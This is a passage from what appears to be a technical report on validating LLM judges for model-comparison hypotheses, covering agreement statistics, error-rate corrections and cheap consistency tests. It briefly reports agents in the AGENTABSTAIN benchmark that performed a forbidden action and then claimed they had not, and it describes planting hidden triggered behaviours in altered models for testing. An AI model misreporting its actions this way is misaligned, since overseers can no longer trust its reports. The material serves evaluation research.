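| 3.4% of items | 80% | 0.18 | 0.74 |

When one label dominates, chance agreement is high, so a few errors are enough to bring kappa close to zero. The judge's directional verdicts are less trustworthy in the bottom row, where nearly nine out of ten are wrong. But the judge did not understand the hypothesis with a kappa of 0.65 any better than the one with 0.18, though a reader might conclude that from the scores.

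AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here K is the number of labels and πₖ is label k's share, averaged over the two raters. This quantity falls when one label dominates, which keeps AC1 from dropping sharply. For the table of 200 items, AC1 is 0.75.

That stability also makes AC1 on its own a poor guide for rare hypotheses. The judge that always answers 0 gets an AC1 of 0.78, which ranks it above a judge that recognises 85% of the applicable items. Kappa is safer if a report has room for only one coefficient, but nine counts take hardly more space and let readers calculate whichever they prefer.

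### Correcting the rates

If we know how often the judge makes each kind of error, we can estimate what the verdicts would have been without the errors. The idea comes from screening tests for disease, for which Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Applied to frequency, it is

$$\text{corrected frequency} = \frac{\text{judge's frequency} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

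With the figures from the table, this gives (0.33 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.85 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.20. This matches the frequency that the humans found because the error rates came from the same 200 items. The correction becomes useful on items that nobody has labelled.

Correcting accuracy as well takes all three labels. Lee and colleagues describe this extension, which uses the whole error table. Suppose the judge now scores 1,000 new items from a source where the hypothesis applies more often, and returns 273 verdicts of +1, 589 of 0 and 138 of -1. Dividing each row of the human-labelled table by its total gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. For example, a true +1 gets a +1 with probability 20/24, or 0.833. The unknown true counts t₊, t₀ and t₋ then satisfy

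$$\begin{aligned}
273 &= 0.833\,t_+ + 0.100\,t_0 + 0.063\,t_- \\
589 &= 0.125\,t_+ + 0.800\,t_0 + 0.188\,t_- \\
138 &= 0.042\,t_+ + 0.100\,t_0 + 0.750\,t_-
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is 240, 680 and 80. The correction lowers the frequency from the judge's 41% to 32% and raises the accuracy from 66% to 75%.

The correction is weakest in the -1 row of the labelled table, which has only 16 items. If the judge had scored two more of them as 0 instead of -1, the corrected accuracy would be 71% instead of 75%. Lee and colleagues warn about this problem with rare labels and suggest merging them or assuming some structure in the table. Merging +1 with -1 would make it impossible to measure accuracy, so the only real options are to label more -1 items or to correct only the frequency.

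Prediction-powered inference is simpler. It measures how much the judge overcounts on the labelled items and subtracts that amount from the judge's figure on the unlabelled ones. In the table, the judge's frequency is 13 percentage points too high, so we subtract 13 points from its frequency on the unlabelled items. Doing the same for +1 and -1 separately also gives a corrected accuracy.

On the 1,000 new items, however, this gives a frequency of 28% instead of 32%. The new source has fewer items to which the hypothesis doesn't apply, so the judge had fewer chances to over-commit and overcounted by less than 13 points. The method assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the items being measured, or a sample weighted to stand in for one. The error table assumes instead that the judge treats a given kind of item the same way everywhere. Lee and colleagues prefer this assumption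 because it can hold even when the mix of items changes.

If the labelled items do come from the same source, prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for judges with two labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They also describe PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

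Their formulas and the one from Lee and colleagues show how well each method would perform for the judge in the table. The calculation assumes 200 labelled items, 1,000 unlabelled items from the same source, and a true frequency of 20%.

| Method | Standard error of frequency |
|---|---|
| Error table | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points |
| Human labels only | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.39) | 2.4 points |

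Two of the three corrections are less precise than throwing the judge's verdicts away and using the 200 human labels directly. PPI++ does better, but the judge's 1,000 verdicts add only about as much as 70 more human labels would. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena: with any of the seven judges they tried, correcting by error table was less precise than using the human labels alone. (On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to reverse this.)

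A judge with these error rates is therefore of little use for measuring a hypothesis that people have already labelled. It is still useful for deciding which of 40 hypotheses people should label, and for finding the rare items to label.

### Error tables that don't transfer

A judge may recognise tables and headings almost perfectly and still be unreliable about politeness. Pooling a few labelled items from each hypothesis can hide this difference, although it requires far fewer labels than the 8,000 needed to label 200 items for each of 40 hypotheses.

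Correcting with the table of 200 items gives an impossible result for the harmful-advice hypothesis. In the table, the judge takes a side on 20% of non-applicable items, so even a hypothesis that never applied should get about 100 directional verdicts on 500 items. The harmful-advice hypothesis got only 17, which makes its corrected frequency -26%. A less extreme mismatch would give a wrong but plausible figure, and the error would go unnoticed.

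Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error when sharing one table between two models. Judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correction with a shared table made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

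The judge's error rates were very different for the two models. Fiedler summarises them by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. J is also the denominator of the correction, so any mismatch in the table gets multiplied by 1/J. (The judge in the table of 200 items has a J of 0.65 for applicability, which multiplies a mismatch by about 1.5.)

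On maths questions, the two values of J weren't clearly different. But with the shared table, Gemma came out 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the models were within 0.3 points of each other. Finding no clear difference between two error tables is therefore not enough to justify sharing them, particularly when the result is close.

Fiedler studied models, and hypotheses probably differ more than models do, since the judge answers a different question for each one. A reasonable compromise is to screen all 40 hypotheses with the raw verdicts and then collect a full set of labels for the five or so that will appear in a report. The researcher can release the other results, clearly marked as uncorrected. A researcher who pools labels should pool them only across similar hypotheses, such as those about formatting, and include enough items from each hypothesis to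 show whether it's an outlier.

Fiedler's reporting checklist applies to judges of hypotheses with little change. The items to report are the correction method, whether the calibration labels were shared, the judge's error rates with intervals, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. If the error rates are poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than looking for a correction that gives a more favourable result.

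### Items with several reasonable verdicts

Some items have more than one right answer, though checking the judge against a human label treats that label as the only one. Suppose the hypothesis is that Model A is more polite, and the only difference between two responses is that Model A's opens with "Sure!" One annotator might give a +1 for a small sign of politeness. Another might give a 0 because the difference seems too trivial to count, and each could well accept the other's label.

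Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that making annotators pick one label on such items can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. They compare this forced choice with asking for every label that could reasonably apply. Two raters may each accept both "yes" and "no" for an item, but when they have to pick one, a cautious rater may choose "yes" and a lenient one "no". The forced labels then show a disagreement that doesn't exist. They can also hide a real disagreement, since two raters may pick the same label when only one would also have accepted the other.

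Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They asked each judge about every item ten times in each format. In one toxicity comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people under forced choice, while Mistral Small ranked second to last. Measured against the sets of acceptable labels, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about which outputs to filter.

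The human labels in that comparison were partly simulated because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed various probabilities that someone who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The size of the effect depends on that assumption. When the probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices did nearly as well as the one based on sets. Simple agreement did worse even at low probabilities.

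They first recommend writing rules that settle the doubtful cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" label and defining when to use it. The rules for ties and unclear items do this here. Where doubt remains, they recommend letting annotators tick every acceptable label. If that's too expensive for the whole sample, they suggest collecting both a single label and every acceptable label for a small part of it. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to estimate how raters pick one label when several are acceptable, and to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

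One way to check the judge is to compare, for each item, the share of people who accept each label with how often the judge accepts it. For the "Sure!" item, if three of four annotators accept +1, two accept 0 and none accepts -1, the human figures are 0.75, 0.5 and 0. A judge that accepts +1 every time, 0 one time in ten and -1 never has figures of 1, 0.1 and 0. The squared differences add up to about 0.22. Averaging this sum over all items gives the judge's score, and lower is better. A judge can't do well on this score by accepting every label, as it could if a verdict counted as right whenever any annotator accepted it.

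Suppose the annotators relabel the 200 items in the table and now accept either 0 or the directional verdict on 14 of the 32 items where they had chosen 0 and the judge had given a directional verdict. If no other items are doubtful, the judge's clear over-commitments fall from 32 to 18. The hypothesis's true frequency is then 20% if doubtful items count as 0 and 27% if they count as directional, and a report should give both figures.

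### Human checks in two abstention benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks had people check abstention labels, but both mean abstention by the model, such as declining to answer a question that has no answer. This report counts that as a behaviour, so a response that shows it would get a +1. The benchmarks' figures therefore don't measure how well a judge recognises that a hypothesis doesn't apply.

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges with the human consensus on whether a response was an abstention:

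| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the judge's abstention count to the true count. On these items, the smallest judge would undercount abstentions by about 3% and the other two by about 20%, even though all three accuracies are almost identical. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest, mainly because it was cheap.

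They also sampled the labelled responses by whether the question called for abstention and by the verdict of an early version of the judge, so the 88% accuracy on this deliberately mixed set could differ from the accuracy on the whole benchmark. More seriously, the judge's prompt includes the dataset's label for whether the model *should* abstain. Although the prompt includes a warning that this label can be wrong, the label might still bias the judge towards the expected answer, and the benchmark then scores models by comparing the judge's verdicts with the same label.

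*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents with access to tools refrain from acting when they should. Each of its 263 task pairs contains one task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version it should not. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 96%, 94% and 98% of them as well designed. These percentages measure the quality of the tasks, not the accuracy of the judge, GPT-5.4, which decides whether an agent's final response is a refusal.

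On tasks that involve changing something, such as sending an email, the benchmark supplements that judge with a program that checks the agent's log for the forbidden action. In 98 runs the agent had taken the action but said in its response that it had not, so a judge that read only the response would have passed those runs. A similar check can be used for hypotheses about behaviour that leaves a trace in the text or the logs, and it needs no human labels.

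## Checking the judge without human labels

Several tests that take less work than human labelling can expose a bad judge first, though only human labels directly show how often a judge is wrong on real responses. Some tests change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses, and count how many verdicts change. Others use items built so that the researcher already knows the right verdict.

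The table lists eight tests roughly in order of cost, including the researcher's time. The prices are for 40 hypotheses on 100 items, with ten hypotheses per call and the same token prices as in the earlier cost estimates.

| Test | Extra cost | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a surface feature by rule | A few lines of code | Missed or invented cases of that feature | Anything a program can't count |
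| Repeat the same call | $1 | Verdicts that change by chance | Errors the judge makes every time |
| Swap the responses | $1 | Position bias | Biases that follow the text, such as one for length |
| Reword or reverse the hypothesis | $1 and new wordings | Verdicts that depend on phrasing | Misreadings that survive the new wording |
| Compare a model with itself | $1 and 100 new responses | Bugs and leaks that favour one model | A judge that guesses |
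| Change the judge model | $1 to $10 | Quirks of one judge | Errors that both judges make |
| Judge one hypothesis per call | $8 | Influence between hypotheses | Errors unrelated to batching |
| Plant a known behaviour | $1 or so, but the most work | Over-commitment and over-abstention on that behaviour | Trouble with subtler behaviours |

### Counting a feature by rule

When Kempf and colleagues compared their judge with a text search for tables, the totals roughly matched, but their figures allow a stricter check. The search found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's, so on at least 13.2% of items (66 of 500), only the preview version's response contained a table. The judge gave a directional verdict on 57 items (11.4%). If the search covered the same responses, the judge missed at least nine of the 66, or about one in seven. Some of those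 zeros may be defensible, because the hypothesis describes tables that make information easier to read and compare, and not every table does.

A second count matches the judge's results less closely. The search found LaTeX equations in 5.2% of the stable version's responses and 11.1% of the preview version's, a difference of 5.9 points. The closest hypothesis, about mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting, had a frequency of 18.8% and an accuracy of 78.7%, for a net score of 10.8 points. The judge may still be right, because a rule is a good check only if it counts what the hypothesis describes, and a response can contain units and symbols without any LaTeX.

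Even a perfect match between totals wouldn't prove that the single verdicts are right. Here is an invented judge that finds exactly as many cases as the rule does:

| | Judge: directional | Judge: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule: a table in only one response** | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| **Rule: a table in both or neither** | 26 | 408 | 434 |
| **Total** | 66 | 434 | 500 |

The rule and the judge both give a total of 13.2%, but the judge missed 26 of the 66 real cases and wrongly counted 26 others, so its errors cancel in the total. Comparing the two item by item reveals these errors and needs no new data, because both columns already exist.

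Kempf and colleagues' data suggest that this can happen with real judges. Two judge models agreed that both versions of Gemma assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of responses. These consistently low totals did not reveal that one of the judges treated nearly identical remarks containing "especially for women" in opposite ways and was just as inconsistent about advice not to walk alone in the dark.

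### Repeating the same call

Sending a judge the same prompt repeatedly shows how much its verdict varies by chance. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The judges compared ten models' responses with a fixed reference response and could answer A, B or tie.

An item's flip rate is the share of the 45 pairs of runs that gave different verdicts. A nine-to-one split gives 9/45, or 20%, and an even split gives 25/45, or 56%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chat prompts, the average flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini changed its verdict on about one item in eight, but the flip rate on those items was about 40%, which is between the rates for eight-to-two and seven-to-three splits.

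Newer judges repeat their verdicts at similar rates. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave five LLM judges from 2026 the same pairs of answers twice. The judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on varied user questions, and 97% to nearly 100% on maths and science questions. Judges repeat fewer verdicts at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

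Random changes largely average out in big totals. Across Gemini's ten runs, each of the ten models kept the same overall result, a win or a loss, against the reference. The accuracy of a hypothesis with 400 directional verdicts should be similarly stable, but a rare hypothesis is more sensitive to random changes. Suppose the judge gives the harmful-advice hypothesis 17 directional verdicts in each of two runs, and only nine of them fall on the same items. The repeat agreement is 96.8%, because only 16 of 500 verdicts have changed. The frequency is 3.4% in both runs, even though almost half of the first run's directional verdicts have disappeared in the second.

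Repeat agreement should therefore also be calculated on the items with a directional verdict in at least one run, which here gives 9 of 25, or 36%. It helps to count changes between a directional verdict and 0 separately from changes between +1 and -1. The published figures don't make this distinction. Ayyagari counts a win that becomes a tie the same as a win that becomes a loss, and Lukassen and colleagues' judges had to pick one of the two answers. How stable judges are when they abstain remains largely unmeasured.

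Two technical faults can distort the test. A provider that caches answers may return the first one again, which makes the judge look more stable than it is. Adding a meaningless unique string to each prompt prevents this. Unreadable answers can also drop out unnoticed. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini's answers had no readable verdict because the text hit the length limit. Enforcing a fixed output format raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8% in the main experiment.

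If many verdicts change, the program can ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how much this helps. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items on which people decided whether an AI system's output meets one written criterion. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and logs of coding agents, averaging 49,400.

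Peng and colleagues tested voting with six judges on a fifth of the items. It helped more on coding logs than on reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. The gain comes early because, if a judge gives the right label for an item 80% of the time, a majority of three votes is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%. But if the judge is right only 20% of the time, a majority of five is right just 6% of the time, because voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final label, whether or not it is correct. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, to measure the noise and report it.

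With three labels, five votes can split two, two and one. Such an item belongs with "unclear".

### Swapping the responses

Lukassen and colleagues measure position bias as the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped, minus the share that change on plain repetition. This excess was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of the five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. Position bias is therefore a much smaller problem for current LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kempf and colleagues used, dates from between those years and wasn't tested, so anyone reusing their setup should measure its position bias.

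Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of these, Tev1 4B, repeated every verdict when given the same prompt again but had an excess of 24 after a swap, so a researcher who ran only the repetition test would have missed the problem.

Position bias is hard to measure with a small sample. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini voted mostly for the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. Only GPT-4o-mini's result is statistically significant, but with 29 questions the difference between the two judges could easily be due to chance.

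A verdict deserves little trust if it changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports results for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. When swapping the answers changed the verdict, the judges matched the reference answer on only 47% to 51% of pairs, no better than chance. When it didn't, they were right on 60% to 69%. Swapping is therefore a good way to find unreliable verdicts, but at least three in ten of the verdicts that stayed the same were still wrong.

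For a judge of hypotheses, inconsistent pairs should be counted as "unclear", although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common advice to record them as ties.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a preference based on their text, and current judges still have some preferences of this kind. All five of the 2026 judges marked down the better answer when it contained padding.

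### Rewording and reversing the hypothesis

To test a blind judge, the researcher has to reverse the behaviour in the hypothesis, for example by replacing "more formal" with "more casual", and run both versions in separate calls. Swapping the model names tests nothing, because the judge never sees them.

| "More formal" | "More casual" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Response 2 | The judge is consistent |
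| Response 1 | Response 1 | The judge favours that response for some other reason |
| Response 1 | "N/A" | Different thresholds, or the two wordings aren't exact opposites |
| "N/A" | "N/A" | Consistent abstention, or a judge that abstains too readily |

The second row is the most useful, because it can expose a preference for longer or more polished text that survives a swap.

Kempf and colleagues didn't run this test, but some of their hypotheses allow a rough version of it. One is that the preview version uses tables, and another, nearly equivalent, is that it uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up Markdown tables. The same judge gave directional verdicts on 57 items for the first and 46 for the second, so at least 11 items got a directional verdict for the first and a 0 for the second. The prompt's rule against relying on "small artifacts" may have made the judge less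 likely to count punctuation.

Two other hypotheses are near-opposites. The claim that the preview version uses clear formatting, headings and sections got 437 directional verdicts, while the claim that the stable version prefers a continuous narrative to structured formats got 78. We would expect this gap if both versions structure most of their responses. The judge can answer "N/A" to the narrative claim because neither response is a narrative, but on the formatting claim the tie-breakers push it to choose the more structured of two structured responses. The gap fits the suspicion that many of the 437 verdicts were near-ties.

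Changing the instructions around the hypothesis can also affect a judge's score. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence that a criterion was met. On coding logs, it raised one judge's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. On research reports, the changes ranged from -4.0 to +1.0. A prompt that works well with one judge therefore needs testing again with the next. There is less evidence about rewording the criterion itself. In *BMMS*, a suite for measuring whether models follow written policies, Rhodes and Singer (2026) specify a test that restates each rule three times, but they haven't run it. The test is also meant to check whether the model's behaviour depends on the wording, so it wouldn't measure the judge.

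### Comparing a model with itself

For this test, the researcher samples two responses to each prompt from the same model and calls one "Model A". Since the names are arbitrary, +1 and -1 are equally likely, and accuracy should be near 50% for every hypothesis. With m directional verdicts, about 95% of results should lie within 98/√m percentage points of 50%, which is 10 points for 100 verdicts and 5 points for 400. With 40 hypotheses, one or two will fall outside this range by chance.

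A larger deviation means something treats the two sides differently. The program may always show Model A first or cut off only Model B's responses.

When a model is compared with itself, frequency can be anything from 0% to 100%, because two responses from the same model often differ in length or formatting. This frequency is still useful as a baseline. If "uses more headings" has a frequency of 80% when a model is compared with itself, a frequency of 87% between two models is weak evidence of a difference between them.

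Google DeepMind ran a version of this test by having its diffing agent compare identical models, for which it should have reported no difference. The team describes the false positive rate as generally low, but shows it only in a chart. They expect that generating and validating hypotheses in separate runs would reduce it further. A pipeline like Kempf and colleagues' can also be run from the start on identical models. Any hypothesis about "Model A" that passes the held-out test is then a false positive.

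A judge that guesses will pass this test, and so will a program that fails to undo the swap, because both produce 50% accuracy. The test also misses a preference for longer text when both sides are equally long on average, because the preference then cancels out.

A variation that needs no new responses is to put the *same* response in both positions. The right answer is then always that neither shows more of the behaviour, so every directional verdict is over-commitment. But identical texts are the easiest ties to recognise, so a judge that passes this test may still over-commit on texts that are merely similar.

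### Changing the judge model

Rhodes and Singer's suite takes rules from documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and tests each with four prompts. The judge labels each response compliant, marginal, a violation or not applicable. The first three labels count as 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of non-compliance. "Not applicable" is for responses that don't test the rule, such as a refusal to discuss the scenario, and is left out of the score. If a rule's four responses each get a different label, non-compliance is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5. Counting "not applicable" as a violation would raise it to 0.625.

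They report the excluded share separately and also calculate how scores would change if every excluded response were a violation. On the Model Spec, this would lower the scores of the three models they checked by 1.3 to 2.9 points and leave the ranking unchanged. The calculation is useful here because they excluded fewer than 5% of responses. It would not be informative for the harmful-advice hypothesis, where nearly all the verdicts are 0.

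Rhodes and Singer saved every response, so they could change the judge without querying the models again. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored responses 0.037 higher on average than the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.098 lower. One model's score varied by 0.216 depending on the judge. But the ranking barely changed. Each replacement judge reversed only one pair of models, and those two were 0.02 apart.

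This suggests that a ranking of hypotheses would depend less on the choice of judge than any single frequency or accuracy would. But the models in that study had widely spread scores, from about 0.55 to 0.88, and rankings are less stable when scores are closer. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should plausibly beat the other. Twelve of those expectations held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge.

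Kempf and colleagues saw something similar when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to judge the hidden gender assumption. Both judges found it rare, but on English prompts they disagreed about whether the original or the fine-tuned model showed it more often. The differences between the two models were too small to be significant, and reporting only one judge would have hidden the fact that their direction depended on the judge.

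A second judge can expose only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If this means shared errors as a percentage of the errors that either judge made, and both judges make equally many, then a second judge would repeat about 28% of the first one's errors on reports and 34% on logs, and disagreement between the two would reveal the rest.

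One of the differences is that, on coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated a condition that had never been triggered as if the output had to meet it. A judge of hypotheses that did the same would give a -1 when it should abstain with a 0.

However, Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues, such as an emotional tone, changed the verdicts of LLM judges and typed decision models on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Xu's panel of three fact-checking judges was unanimous in about half of the cases where it committed to a wrong verdict. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement reliably identifies items that someone should read.

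### Judging one hypothesis per call

Batching several questions into one call can make a judge less accurate, because the judge has to search the same text for evidence on all of them. Peng and colleagues compared judging criteria in batches with judging them one at a time. On research reports, the effects were small and went in both directions. On coding logs, every judge's score fell once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

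Kempf and colleagues put up to ten hypotheses in a call, but with only two responses of at most 1,024 tokens each. These inputs are much closer in length to the reports than to the logs, so the damage is probably modest. The comparison is imperfect because the RuVerBench judges read one output at a time and could not abstain.

Rerunning a sample with one hypothesis per call tests whether batching affects the verdicts. The measure is how many more verdicts change than when the same batched calls are simply repeated. Fifty items and 40 hypotheses take 2,000 calls, which cost about $4. If the judge finds most hypotheses less often in single calls, batching was probably encouraging it to find something to say about each one. If verdicts change without a pattern, batches of two or three may be a good compromise. The test can't show which of the two verdicts is right, but Peng and colleagues' results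 favour single calls when the texts are long.

### Planting a known behaviour

Google DeepMind's altered models are good for testing a judge because the researchers know both the trigger and the behaviour. A program adds a hidden instruction, such as never to use the letter "e", only if another LLM confirms that the prompt meets the trigger. On all other prompts, the altered model is the same as the original.

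Suppose the trigger is quotation marks in the prompt. A researcher can take 50 prompts with quotation marks and 50 without, and use a program to confirm that the letter is omitted where it should be. The right verdict is +1 on the first 50 and 0 on the others. If the judge returns 45 verdicts of +1 on the first group and four directional verdicts on the second, it recognises 90% of applicable items and over-commits on 8% of the rest. The 95% intervals are wide (78–97% and 2–19%), but this is the only one of the eight tests that measures both errors on a hypothesis with a trigger.

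A decoy hypothesis makes the test harder. The researcher shows the judge the same responses, but with the hypothesis that the model avoids the letter "e" when the prompt mentions an *animal*. When a prompt has quotation marks but no animal, the response clearly avoids "e" but the hypothesis doesn't apply, so the right verdict is 0, whereas a judge that ignores triggers will return +1.

Google DeepMind scored its agent's findings by giving half a point for the exact trigger and half a point for the exact behaviour, with a quarter point for either part if it was too narrow. One finding, that the altered model answered English prompts of under about 175 characters in French, got full marks. The planted trigger was a prompt of under 30 words. The finding about Python indentation got 0 for the trigger and 0.5 for the behaviour. Two answers that were too narrow would also total 0.5, so reporting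 the two scores separately is more informative.

Planted behaviours tend to be too easy to detect. Google DeepMind designed subtler ones for another experiment because an agent that saw only one model could often spot the originals. It had the model rewrite its own responses, for example to make them about 10% longer, while changing as little else as possible. Pope and colleagues' judge also separated planted personas far better than real interventions. Rewritten responses are therefore better for testing whether a judge can handle small differences.

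Fine-tuned models are poorly suited to this test because training can change more than the intended behaviour. When Google DeepMind's agent examined the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, it missed that behaviour but reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. Spot checks supported several of these differences, so a judge that confirmed them wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

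### A minimum set for a small budget

For 40 hypotheses and 500 items, about $5 and a day's work cover the following:

1. Count by rule whatever a program can count, such as length, tables or emojis, and compare it with the verdicts item by item.
2. Choose 100 items and judge them twice more, once in the same order and once swapped. This takes 800 calls and about $2.
3. Put the same response in both positions on 50 items. Any hypothesis that gets more than a few directional verdicts needs a better rule for ties.
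4. Plant one behaviour with a trigger, on 50 prompts that meet the trigger and 50 that don't, and include a decoy hypothesis.
5. Run a second judge from another company on the 100 items from step 2, and read the disagreements on the hypotheses that will appear in the results.

If a hypothesis is rare, the researcher should choose the 100 items in step 2 by the judge's first verdict and weight them, as with human labels. Leaving out the zeros would make the judge appear only to withdraw its verdicts.

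If the budget covers only one of the paid tests, it should be the planted behaviour with its decoy. A judge can pass the repetition and swap tests by returning 0 every time, but to pass this one it must distinguish a hypothesis that applies from one that doesn't.
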